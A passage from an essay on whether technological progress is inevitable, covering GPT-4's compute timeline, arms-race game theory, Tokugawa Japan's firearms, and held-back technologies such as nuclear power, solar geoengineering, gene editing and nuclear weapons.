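The lack of draught animals remains the determinist's best explanation of why ancient Mexico had wheeled toys but no carts. The llamas that Drago mentions lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres away. Drago's point that people can push carts themselves is better, but Western Europeans also long overlooked the wheelbarrow, a simple and useful machine. They took it up only around 1200, after using carts for thousands of years. In Mexico, wheeled transport began only after the Spanish introduced it.

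Maas also describes how the English did without mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A determinist can fairly reply that such mills were running elsewhere in Europe, so the technology had arrived and only its adoption in England lagged, but a mistaken belief was still enough to cause that lag.

People chose these cases for their long delays, just as Ogburn and Thomas chose theirs because different people had made the same invention at about the same time, so neither collection shows the typical delay. The slow cases refute the claim that invention always follows quickly, but not the claim that it happens eventually.

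### Losing an inventor and losing an input

Merton himself saw that multiples do not make a discovery inevitable under all conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued against officials who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying only one team to work on each problem. Historians usually know who succeeded, he wrote, but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. If funders reduce the number too far, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

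Suppose, in the Poisson model, that ten teams are working on an invention and that each contributes 0.2 to λ over five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent. If one team drops out, the chance falls only to 83 percent. If all ten stay but lose something they all need, so that each contributes a quarter as much, the chance falls to 39 percent.

Barnett and colleagues cite a case that shows this kind of dependence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Either man would have been enough, but both needed cheap electricity and cryolite, a mineral that then came almost entirely from one mine in Greenland. If Denmark, which controlled the mine, had refused to sell cryolite, that would have hindered the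 process more than losing Hall. Chemists later learned to make cryolite artificially, so even a refusal would only have delayed the process.

Money mattered in the same way to the jet engine, another of their examples. Frank Whittle patented his design in Britain in 1930 but let the patent lapse in 1935, when the Air Ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee. An aircraft manufacturer backed Hans von Ohain in Germany, and his engine flew in 1939, almost two years before Whittle's. British neglect delayed Whittle's engine but could not stop von Ohain's, which had separate funding.

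### Was GPT-4 quick to arrive?

Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to date the computing power behind GPT-4 to 2020, two years before the model was trained. They do not show the calculation, but a rough check is possible. Epoch AI, a research group where Barnett and both colleagues used to work, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020, can in theory perform 312 trillion operations a second. If a large training run achieves 35 percent of that, 25,000 chips would need about 85 days. The A100 was about two and a half times as fast as its 2017 predecessor, so finishing in the same time would have taken more than 60,000 of the older chips. A very rich company might have managed that before 2020, but nobody was spending on that scale to train a language model. The date is therefore reasonable for when such a run became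 affordable, though not for when it first became possible.

Two years is fast, but the wait looks short partly because Barnett and colleagues start counting from the last prerequisite to arrive. Anyone who chooses the starting point afterwards can make most inventions look prompt. Google researchers published GPT-4's underlying design in 2017, five years before OpenAI trained the model. Penicillin's wait falls from eleven years to four if one counts from 1935, when the first sulfa drug convinced doctors that a chemical could cure bacterial infections inside the body.

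The date when computing power became available also depended on human choices. Nvidia, for example, developed its chips largely for video games. Maas suggests that AI based on neural networks may have come decades late because early funding and attention went to a rival approach that programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules.

If OpenAI had decided not to train GPT-4, another company would probably have trained something similar within a few years. Google announced its large language model PaLM in April 2022, having trained it with roughly an eighth of the computing power used for GPT-4. By early 2024, Google and Anthropic both had models about as capable as GPT-4. These later models are weaker evidence than PaLM, because by then GPT-4 had shown what was possible and investors were eager to fund more.

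But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured both the A100 and the chips Google designed for itself, which is why so many proposals to slow AI involve controlling AI chips. If Barnett and colleagues are right that a shortage of computing power held back GPT-4, a longer shortage would have delayed it further.

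## Competition between states and firms

Competition is the usual explanation for why people end up using inventions they would rather do without. The fact that a second inventor may be ready to step in does not explain this. Allan Dafoe thinks competition accounts for the long-run patterns of history, and he calls his version of the theory *military–economic adaptationism*.

### How competition forces adoption

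Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that new technology gives people an option and competition forces them to take it. Many groups may ignore a technology at first. Then one group adopts it and gains an advantage, such as a stronger army or cheaper goods, which it uses to win land, customers or capital from the others. The others must then adopt the technology too or keep losing.

Competition can spread a technology even if nobody likes the result. Dafoe believes that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution, yet farming spread across most of the world. A likely reason is that farmland feeds many more people than hunting grounds of the same size, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours.

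Wars are rare, so the pressure comes mostly from governments trying to foresee and prevent defeat. This makes the theory hard to test, because a government may copy a powerful neighbour out of fear or simply out of admiration. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly shapes its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still push governments to reform.

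Costs can have a similar effect without any threat of war. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Thomas Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy because each town controlled its own supply. Parliament set up a national grid in 1926, so peacetime costs were enough to change this, although Dafoe says the local system lasted until the Second World War made it too expensive. The pressure is much weaker on a company with no rivals. AT&T could shelve its answering machine for years because its customers had no other network to join.

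### Japan

Dafoe uses Japan as an example of a society that decided against a militarily useful technology, only for outsiders to overrule the decision.

European-style matchlock guns reached Japan in the 1540s, during more than a century of war between regional lords, and Japanese smiths were copying them within about two years. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified the country by about 1590, and gunners made up about 30 percent of the army he then sent to invade Korea. After his death the Tokugawa family took power, ruling as shoguns from 1603. They restricted gunmaking to approved orders, and in one town paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made anything. The smiths of Sakai, another gunmaking centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year around 1700.

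Dafoe says that the Japanese "uninvented" firearms and forgot how to make them. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, had told a similar story in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* but drew the opposite lesson, that people can control technology. In *a giant step back* (1979), Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's reviewer doubted that the example of a closed feudal country in a long peace could prove so much.

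Historians of Japan have since rejected the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence from the records of the domains, the territories that lords governed. In part of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. Peasants used guns mainly to hunt and to protect crops from boars and deer. Knowledge of gunmaking also survived, and gunsmiths in the two main centres won permission to take private orders in 1731 and 1746.

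The Japanese did largely give up shooting at each other. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither side would fire on the other. Enomoto writes that when peasants took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. The great exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–8, and even after that a new lord gave the surviving rebels their guns back.

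So Perrin's example fails, and Dafoe's needs correcting. Japan kept its guns, but with no wars to fight it had little reason to improve them, while European and American armies continued to improve theirs. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers, to demand that Japan open its ports. He said he would return with more ships. He did so early the next year, and the shogunate signed a treaty.

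Competition then resumed inside Japan. The shogunate and several domains bought foreign weapons, and in 1866 the Chōshū domain used modern rifles to defeat a larger army sent by the shogunate. The shogunate fell soon afterwards. Howell's *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024) describes the fighting of those years as the first large-scale conflict in Japan for two centuries, and argues that it was more than a consequence of the political upheaval.

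The new government, which ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor from 1868, abolished the domains, introduced conscription and sent officials and students abroad to learn Western industry. The first railway opened in 1872. Japan won a war against Russia in 1905.

The events from 1853 onwards fit Dafoe's theory well. But the shogunate had closed the country in the 1630s, more than 200 years earlier, so competition can take a very long time to reverse a country's choice. Wiblin attributed the delay to the sea, which made Japan hard to invade. A country on the open plains of Asia would have had to keep up with its neighbours all along. Dafoe was also looking for a clean example, so this case shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

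### Two centuries of adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for evidence that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology. Their data covered 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They expected countries to adopt technology faster when several countries have similar power than when one or two dominate, because governments would worry more about falling behind.

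They measured a country's power by its average share of the world's total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. If πᵢ is the share of country i and there are n countries, the concentration of power is

C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

C is 0 when all countries have equal shares of power and 1 when one country has all the power. If one of four countries has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each, the squared shares add up to 0.52, and C is √(0.27/0.75), or 0.6. The actual value of C ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

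When concentration fell by one standard deviation from its average, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of a typical technology per person grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. Over ten years, use would grow by almost three quarters instead of about half. The effect is large, but countries also adopted technology fairly quickly at average concentration. The link became about 20 percent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat.

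They illustrate the process with Sweden, whose parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Everyone already knew that trains could move troops, but the war made defence seem more urgent. Power had become only a third of a standard deviation less concentrated in the years before the vote, so the case is better evidence that a war can change a parliament's policy than that the index matters.

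Milner and Solstad used a Granger test to check whether past values of one series help predict another, after accounting for the second series' own past. Past concentration helped predict adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. They say this shows only which change tends to come first. A third factor could still drive both.

The evidence is also more limited than the 82,567 observations in their main analysis suggest, because all countries face the same concentration of power in a given year, which leaves fewer than 200 separate readings of it. When the researchers reduced the data to one observation a year, the link remained, but it shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy.

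The study provides little evidence on whether anyone can refuse a technology for good, because it covers technologies that became important and that many countries used. It also concerns adoption, and Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for these 20 technologies. Their results therefore do not show that rivalry between states makes new technologies arrive sooner.

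The same paper describes how governments often obstruct new technologies by restricting imports, granting monopolies, setting prohibitive safety standards and letting established industries sue newcomers. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by Comin and Hobijn that the effect of lobbying equals half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. In their theory, a government weighs pressure from industries that would lose from a new technology against the danger of being weaker than its rivals, and often yields to the industries when it feels safe.

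A few dominant powers can also agree to keep a technology from everyone else. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology despite their rivalry. Milner and Solstad compare this to collusion between large companies. They think such control matters most for cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make computer chips, and admit that their theory of competition may apply less well there.

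### A two-player example

Competition pushes people to build only if building leaves them better off than holding back. A simple game shows when it does. Two parties, such as countries or companies, each decide once whether to build a technology, without knowing the other's choice. A party that builds alone gains 6, and a party that holds back while the other builds loses 8. The technology also does its builder some harm, d. The table gives one party's result.

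| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 6 − d | −d |
| Hold back | 0 | −8 |

Suppose first that d is 2. If the other party holds back, building earns 4 instead of nothing. If the other party builds, building cuts the loss from 8 to 2. So whatever each party expects the other to do, it builds, and both lose 2 when both could have lost nothing by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually mean this by an arms race.

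If d is 7, a party that builds alone ends up 1 worse off, so each prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other builds, it is still better to lose 7 by building than 8 by holding back. The outcome now depends on trust. Let q be the chance that the other party builds. Building is then worth 6(1 − q) − d on average and holding back is worth −8q, so holding back is better if

q < (d − 6)/2

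If d is 7, each party should hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to build. If d is 9, holding back is always better, because even a party certain that its rival will build would lose 8 by holding back and 9 by building.

So far the harm has fallen only on whoever builds. A pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control would not stop at a border. Suppose instead that everyone suffers d if anyone builds. A party that holds back while the other builds now loses 8 + d, and building would reduce its loss to d. However large the harm is, a party that knows its rival will build does better by building too. Holding back is best only if

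q < (d − 6)/(d + 2)

The next table shows how likely the other party can be to build before holding back stops being the better choice.

| Harm d | Harm falls on the builder | Harm falls on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Building is always better | Building is always better |
| 7 | 50% | 11% |
| 9 | Holding back is always better | 27% |
| 50 | Holding back is always better | 85% |

When a technology would harm both sides, they will both hold back only if they trust each other or can verify what the other is doing. They need less trust as the harm grows, because each has more to gain from the chance that neither builds it.

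This result assumes that a second project adds nothing to the danger. If each project carries its own risk of an accident, a second one adds to the harm, and if it adds more than 8, a party should hold back even if it knows its rival is building.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who say this predict that a rival will build the technology anyway, and they use that prediction to justify building it themselves. But even a correct prediction may not justify building. In the game where d is 9 and the harm falls only on the builder, knowing that a rival will build is no reason to build too.

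Grace makes this point about AI with a game called the suicide race. Each side owns ten units of value, and building costs one. If anyone builds, everyone loses everything. A party that builds therefore loses 11, while one that holds back loses at most 10, even if its rival builds. Both sides suffer the harm, as in the second version of the game above, but here they lose everything, so a party that falls behind has nothing left for its rival to take.

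Few people are certain of ruin, so Grace also considers a 50 percent chance of it. A side that builds alone and avoids ruin takes the other's ten units. At those odds, each side does best by doing whatever the other does. Grace's payoffs imply that building is always best when the chance of ruin is below 45 percent, and never best when it is above 90 percent.

Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore a disagreement about danger. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring abundance and little harm, so they see little downside to a race. Someone who thinks ruin is nearly certain sees nothing to gain from racing. But the outcome depends on what the parties themselves believe. A cautious government cannot count on fear to restrain a rival that thinks the technology is safe. Grace suggests that spreading good information may achieve much of what a treaty would, since people don't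 need an agreement to avoid doing what they know would kill them.

Where the harm is shared but not total, the prediction justifies building, at least for a party that considers only its own interests. But acting on the prediction can also make it true. In the game with d at 9, if each side builds because it expects the other to, both lose 9 when both could have lost nothing. Rivalry seems to make countries react to one another. Milner and Solstad found that countries respond more strongly to their neighbours' adoption of technology when power is less concentrated.

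The prediction also leaves out how much later the rival would finish and any choices besides building and waiting. In a more detailed model, Grace found a case in which one side should spend everything on safety while its rival races, because half the benefit of that safety work goes to the rival. Grace admits these models probably aren't very good and uses them mainly to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

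Verification can change the payoffs as well as increase trust. Suppose each party can see the other start to build and can catch up before the lead is worth anything. Building alone no longer earns 6 − d, because the other side soon builds too and both end up with −d. Holding back is then better even when d is only 2. This requires inspectors or some other source of information to detect a project early enough. It would not work for a technology that someone could finish in secret or that gave the first builder a decisive lead at once.

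The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. He concedes that humanity does not act together very well at present, but he thinks the trend is towards more deliberate collective action, and that people could build technology to help with it. In the game, q would then fall over time. If so, delay has a further benefit, since it gives people longer to develop ways of checking on each other. The trend is uncertain, though, and rivalry between the United States and China over AI may work against it.

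Japan is a good example of such a change. Its domains had fought for more than a century, and villages had needed weapons against plunderers and aggressive neighbours. Enomoto explains that after unification, villagers could mostly leave their security to the domains. Villages registered their guns with the domain and decided who could be trusted with one. One man lost his gun because his village judged him selfish. Hideyoshi and the Tokugawa had imposed this order by conquest, and the shogunate maintained it with brutal threats, so it is a poor model for agreements between equals. The order greatly reduced armed conflict among the Japanese for more than two centuries, but it did not limit foreign navies.

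## Technologies that were held back

People sometimes give up a valuable technology, even though competition should make this rare. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), which Jeffrey Heninger wrote for the research group AI Impacts, examines nuclear power, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each case, someone who could expect a large gain gave it up because of harm that would fall mainly on others.

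The estimated gains are enormous for society but much smaller for anyone in a position to act.

| Technology | Estimated value to society | What one party might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, perhaps tens of thousands | A share of up to $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
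| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Billions of dollars in extra profit for a vaccine maker |

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an overview by AI Impacts, acknowledges that "it's not clear whether the temptation was closer to $10B or $1T". It calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Forgoing a technology shows little restraint if nobody could have made the trillion dollars from it.

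### Nuclear power

Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. AI Impacts estimated what Americans lose because new plants are so expensive. They use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of it came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, they would save

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives but hardly any money. The calculation assumes that American companies could build reactors as cheaply as South Korean companies, which pay about a quarter as much.

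American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Protesters stopped individual plants but never won a national ban. AI Impacts mainly blames the delays and higher costs on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its safety rules and often changed them while a plant was under construction. In its overview, the group goes further and attributes a tenfold rise in costs to safety oversight.

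That is probably too simple. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied the costs of 107 American plants. Engineers often assume that cost falls as x^(−b), where x is the total capacity built so far. The learning rate is then

LR = 1 − 2^(−b),

the share of the cost that disappears each time capacity doubles. Forecasts for nuclear power assume rates between 1 and 10 percent. The actual American rate was −115 percent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. After three doublings, a 6 percent learning rate would have cut the cost to 83 percent of its original level. At the actual rate it rose almost tenfold.

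Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and scheduling. Regulation contributed a lot to these costs. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites a government database that attributed most of the increase to "accountability type requirements", including regulatory reviews, inspections and testing. Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but they attribute only about 30 percent of that rise directly to safety procedures that interfered with work on site. Another 30 percent came from redesign, partly for safety, and the rest from workers getting less done, often because they were waiting for tools or materials. Direct spending on this building is 3 to 4 percent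 of a plant's cost, so the shares may differ for the rest of the plant.

Growth in demand for electricity also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Some of the American slowdown in building reactors would therefore have happened whatever the rules were.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that costs rose much less in many of the other countries than in the United States, and fell in some, and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argued that the study chose data selectively and left out interest. Interest matters because construction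 slowed so much. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke) reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that 150 to 200 months was routine by the late 1970s. If a company spends evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, interest multiplies the final bill by (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT). At 7 percent, interest adds 20 percent over five years and 70 percent over fourteen.

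China is the best evidence that the cost of building reactors need not rise. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They credit stable rules, domestic suppliers and cheap state loans. Independent checks on Chinese costs are scarce, but builders there usually finish a reactor in five or six years.

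AI Impacts argues that limits on construction also stopped the nuclear industry from learning to build more cheaply. Lack of practice can't have started the rise in costs, since costs were rising while American utilities were building dozens of plants. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest. But lack of practice probably made the problem worse later. When Americans tried building again at two sites in the 2010s, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it after spending $9 billion. The other project, Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than twice its original estimate of $14 billion.

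Italy and Germany ended nuclear power by political decision. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and all four Italian reactors had closed by 1990. The government elected in 2008 estimated that abandoning nuclear power had cost Italy more than €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to €1.8 billion a year. It planned to build new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

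Fukushima also led Angela Merkel's government to close Germany's reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha that closing about half of the reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage. They also estimated that the added air pollution killed another 1,100 people a year. They put the benefit of less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion a year.

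Nuclear power has substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues say, and both countries used them. Germany burned more coal, and Italy bought electricity from its neighbours, some of it nuclear. Coal was a poor substitute, costing billions of dollars and killing a thousand people a year, but Germany chose it anyway. These cases show that a rich democracy can halt a valuable technology within its borders, but not that it would do so without a substitute.

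The halts may not last. On 23 September 2026 Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The government has a year to write rules on licensing, waste and sites. The law does not authorise any reactors, and the small ones that the government prefers have no commercial record in Europe. Italy has had no working reactor for 36 years, so rebuilding the industry will take much longer than changing the law. In Germany, former plant managers told the government in June that restarting reactors was feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) says that experts in the economics ministry reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready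 for the market. By December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) regarded Germany as the big open question.

### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. AI Impacts estimates that an artificial version would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and that the worldwide benefit would be $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain only around $10 billion a year, a hundredth to a thousandth of the total.

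Scientists were the first to hold geoengineering back. A Soviet climatologist proposed it in 1974, but before 2006 researchers published only one or two papers a year on it, and AI Impacts describes a taboo against the subject. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing for research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Growing frustration with climate policy probably contributed to the increase, but its speed suggests that many researchers had already been interested but kept quiet.

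Outdoor experiments met stronger opposition. British researchers planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon, but cancelled the test in 2012 after a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for such work. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having flown the balloon.

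Opponents worried about what could follow the test, not about its two kilograms of dust. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports their fear that small tests would lead to billionaires or single countries changing the climate without anyone else's consent. They also fear that a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Governments have other good reasons not to deploy geoengineering. Skeptical Science points out that the particles would disrupt rainfall and might damage the ozone layer, while the oceans would keep acidifying. A country that started spraying could also be blamed for any late monsoon, since it would struggle to prove that the spraying wasn't the cause. AI Impacts considers these risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Many scientists disagree. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About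 Blocking Out the Sun?*, describes a warning from more than 40 experts that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences.

AI Impacts finds the lack of geoengineering deployment unsurprising, partly because warming has not yet done most of its expected damage, but it finds the lack of research harder to explain. Opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they oppose experiments. Geoengineering is the best example of people holding back a technology by preventing the work that would make it usable.

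Private companies have joined universities and governments in working on solar geoengineering. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Stardust, a better-funded company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. The same year, the British government's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor experiments.

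Some American states have moved in the opposite direction and banned geoengineering, starting with Tennessee in 2024 and followed by Florida and Louisiana in 2025. In Florida an offender can face five years in prison. Some supporters of these laws believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals. State bans would hardly affect a national programme, whose aircraft could fly from somewhere else, but they make experiments riskier for companies and universities. Opponents have delayed research for decades, and nobody has yet deployed the technology at scale. A government that badly wanted it could still develop it within years.

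### Altering genes

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The method raised hopes of new drugs and gave ambitious scientists some of the best research problems of their careers. It also worried them, because the usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and a bacterium carrying a cancer virus's genes might escape the lab.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, including any that gave bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules matched to the danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The American government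 adopted detailed guidelines in 1976.

The pause delayed the forbidden experiments by about eight months, and the guidelines then restricted how they could be done. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it could not get access to a secure enough laboratory in the United States. Its rivals at the new company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently, and succeeded first. Another team, in San Francisco, broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that officials had not yet certified. The government relaxed its guidelines as experience showed that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared, and human insulin from bacteria went on sale in 1982.

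The pause succeeded partly because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and everyone expected the pause to end soon. It is good evidence that rival scientists can stop together for a few months, but weak evidence about whether they could stop for longer.

Human cloning has been held back for much longer. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, but no scientist there or anywhere else has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby. Sandberg thinks the restriction works simply because very few people want the technology. Cloning is also cruel and inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 females to get two healthy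 babies. The restraint on human cloning is therefore real, but it is weak evidence that people can hold back a technology they want.

More people might want heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. It could remove an inherited disease from a family and might one day improve healthy traits. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and at least one girl seemed to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. The girls had not needed the edit, because doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from passing it on. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

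Chinese guidelines had already forbidden this use of embryos, but with little threat of punishment. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it.

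He Jiankui showed that one determined scientist can break the worldwide norm against heritable gene editing. No other team is known to have done the same since, though rivals would have hurried to catch up if competition worked here as it does with weapons. One reason is that most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Any national advantage from better genes would also take decades to appear, so Barnett and colleagues could make the same argument about editing that they make about cloning. But Grace's point also holds, because countries with the necessary skills stayed out of a race without any agreement to do so.

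At least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working on embryo editing by 2025. Preventive had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman. The companies say they will establish safety before trying to create a child. In the same year three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year moratorium on using the technology. For now heritable editing remains confined to the laboratory, but private money has weakened one of the restraints on it.

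### Nuclear weapons

Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but many governments that could have built them did not. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Matthijs Maas, writing on Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which he says they abandoned. Ten countries have built bombs, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its own. If Maas's count includes all ten, between 21 and 28 countries, or roughly 70 percent, did not build one. Some of those countries only discussed the idea, so the figure overstates how many gave up a serious effort.

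Their reasons differed.

| Country | What it gave up | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Advanced plans, by 1968 | Cost, opposition at home and some confidence in American protection |
| South Korea | A secret programme in the 1970s | American threats to the alliance |
| Taiwan | A secret programme, in 1988 | American pressure after a senior scientist informed the CIA |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes, by 1991 | Civilian rule and an agreement to inspect each other |
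| South Africa | Six finished bombs, by 1991 | The end of the Cold War and of fighting in Angola, and a wish to end its isolation |
| Libya | Centrifuges and bomb designs, in 2003 | Sanctions and the interception of a shipment of parts |

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory, although Russia had kept the launch codes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons and requires other members to accept inspections. Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the basic science secret, but could restrict the materials and equipment, because enriching uranium takes large and expensive plants. He thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on law. For example, the United States could pressure South Korea because it was also defending the country.

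The record only partly supports the claim by Barnett and colleagues that many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing could substitute for them. The five strongest powers all built the bomb, and no treaty has persuaded any of them to give it up. But most other governments that considered building it decided against it, although it offered about as decisive a military advantage as any technology ever has. Some of them had a substitute in an American promise to defend them. The United States made that promise partly to stop them from building the bomb, just as replacements for CFCs existed partly because a government wanted to stop the use of CFCs.

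Maas warns that when a country abandons a weapon because of its risks or political pressure, people tend to assume later that the weapon was never practical. He lists designs that even the nuclear powers left unbuilt, including Edward Teller's idea for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Military planners had little use for such a bomb, since smaller ones could already destroy any city. Maas accepts that lack of usefulness explains some of his cases, but argues that treaty commitments and fear of the risks explain others.

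Restraint has so far confined nuclear weapons to a few countries, but it is under strain. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up its Soviet weapons, and later invaded. Polls in South Korea now regularly show that most people favour building a bomb. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

### Blinding laser weapons

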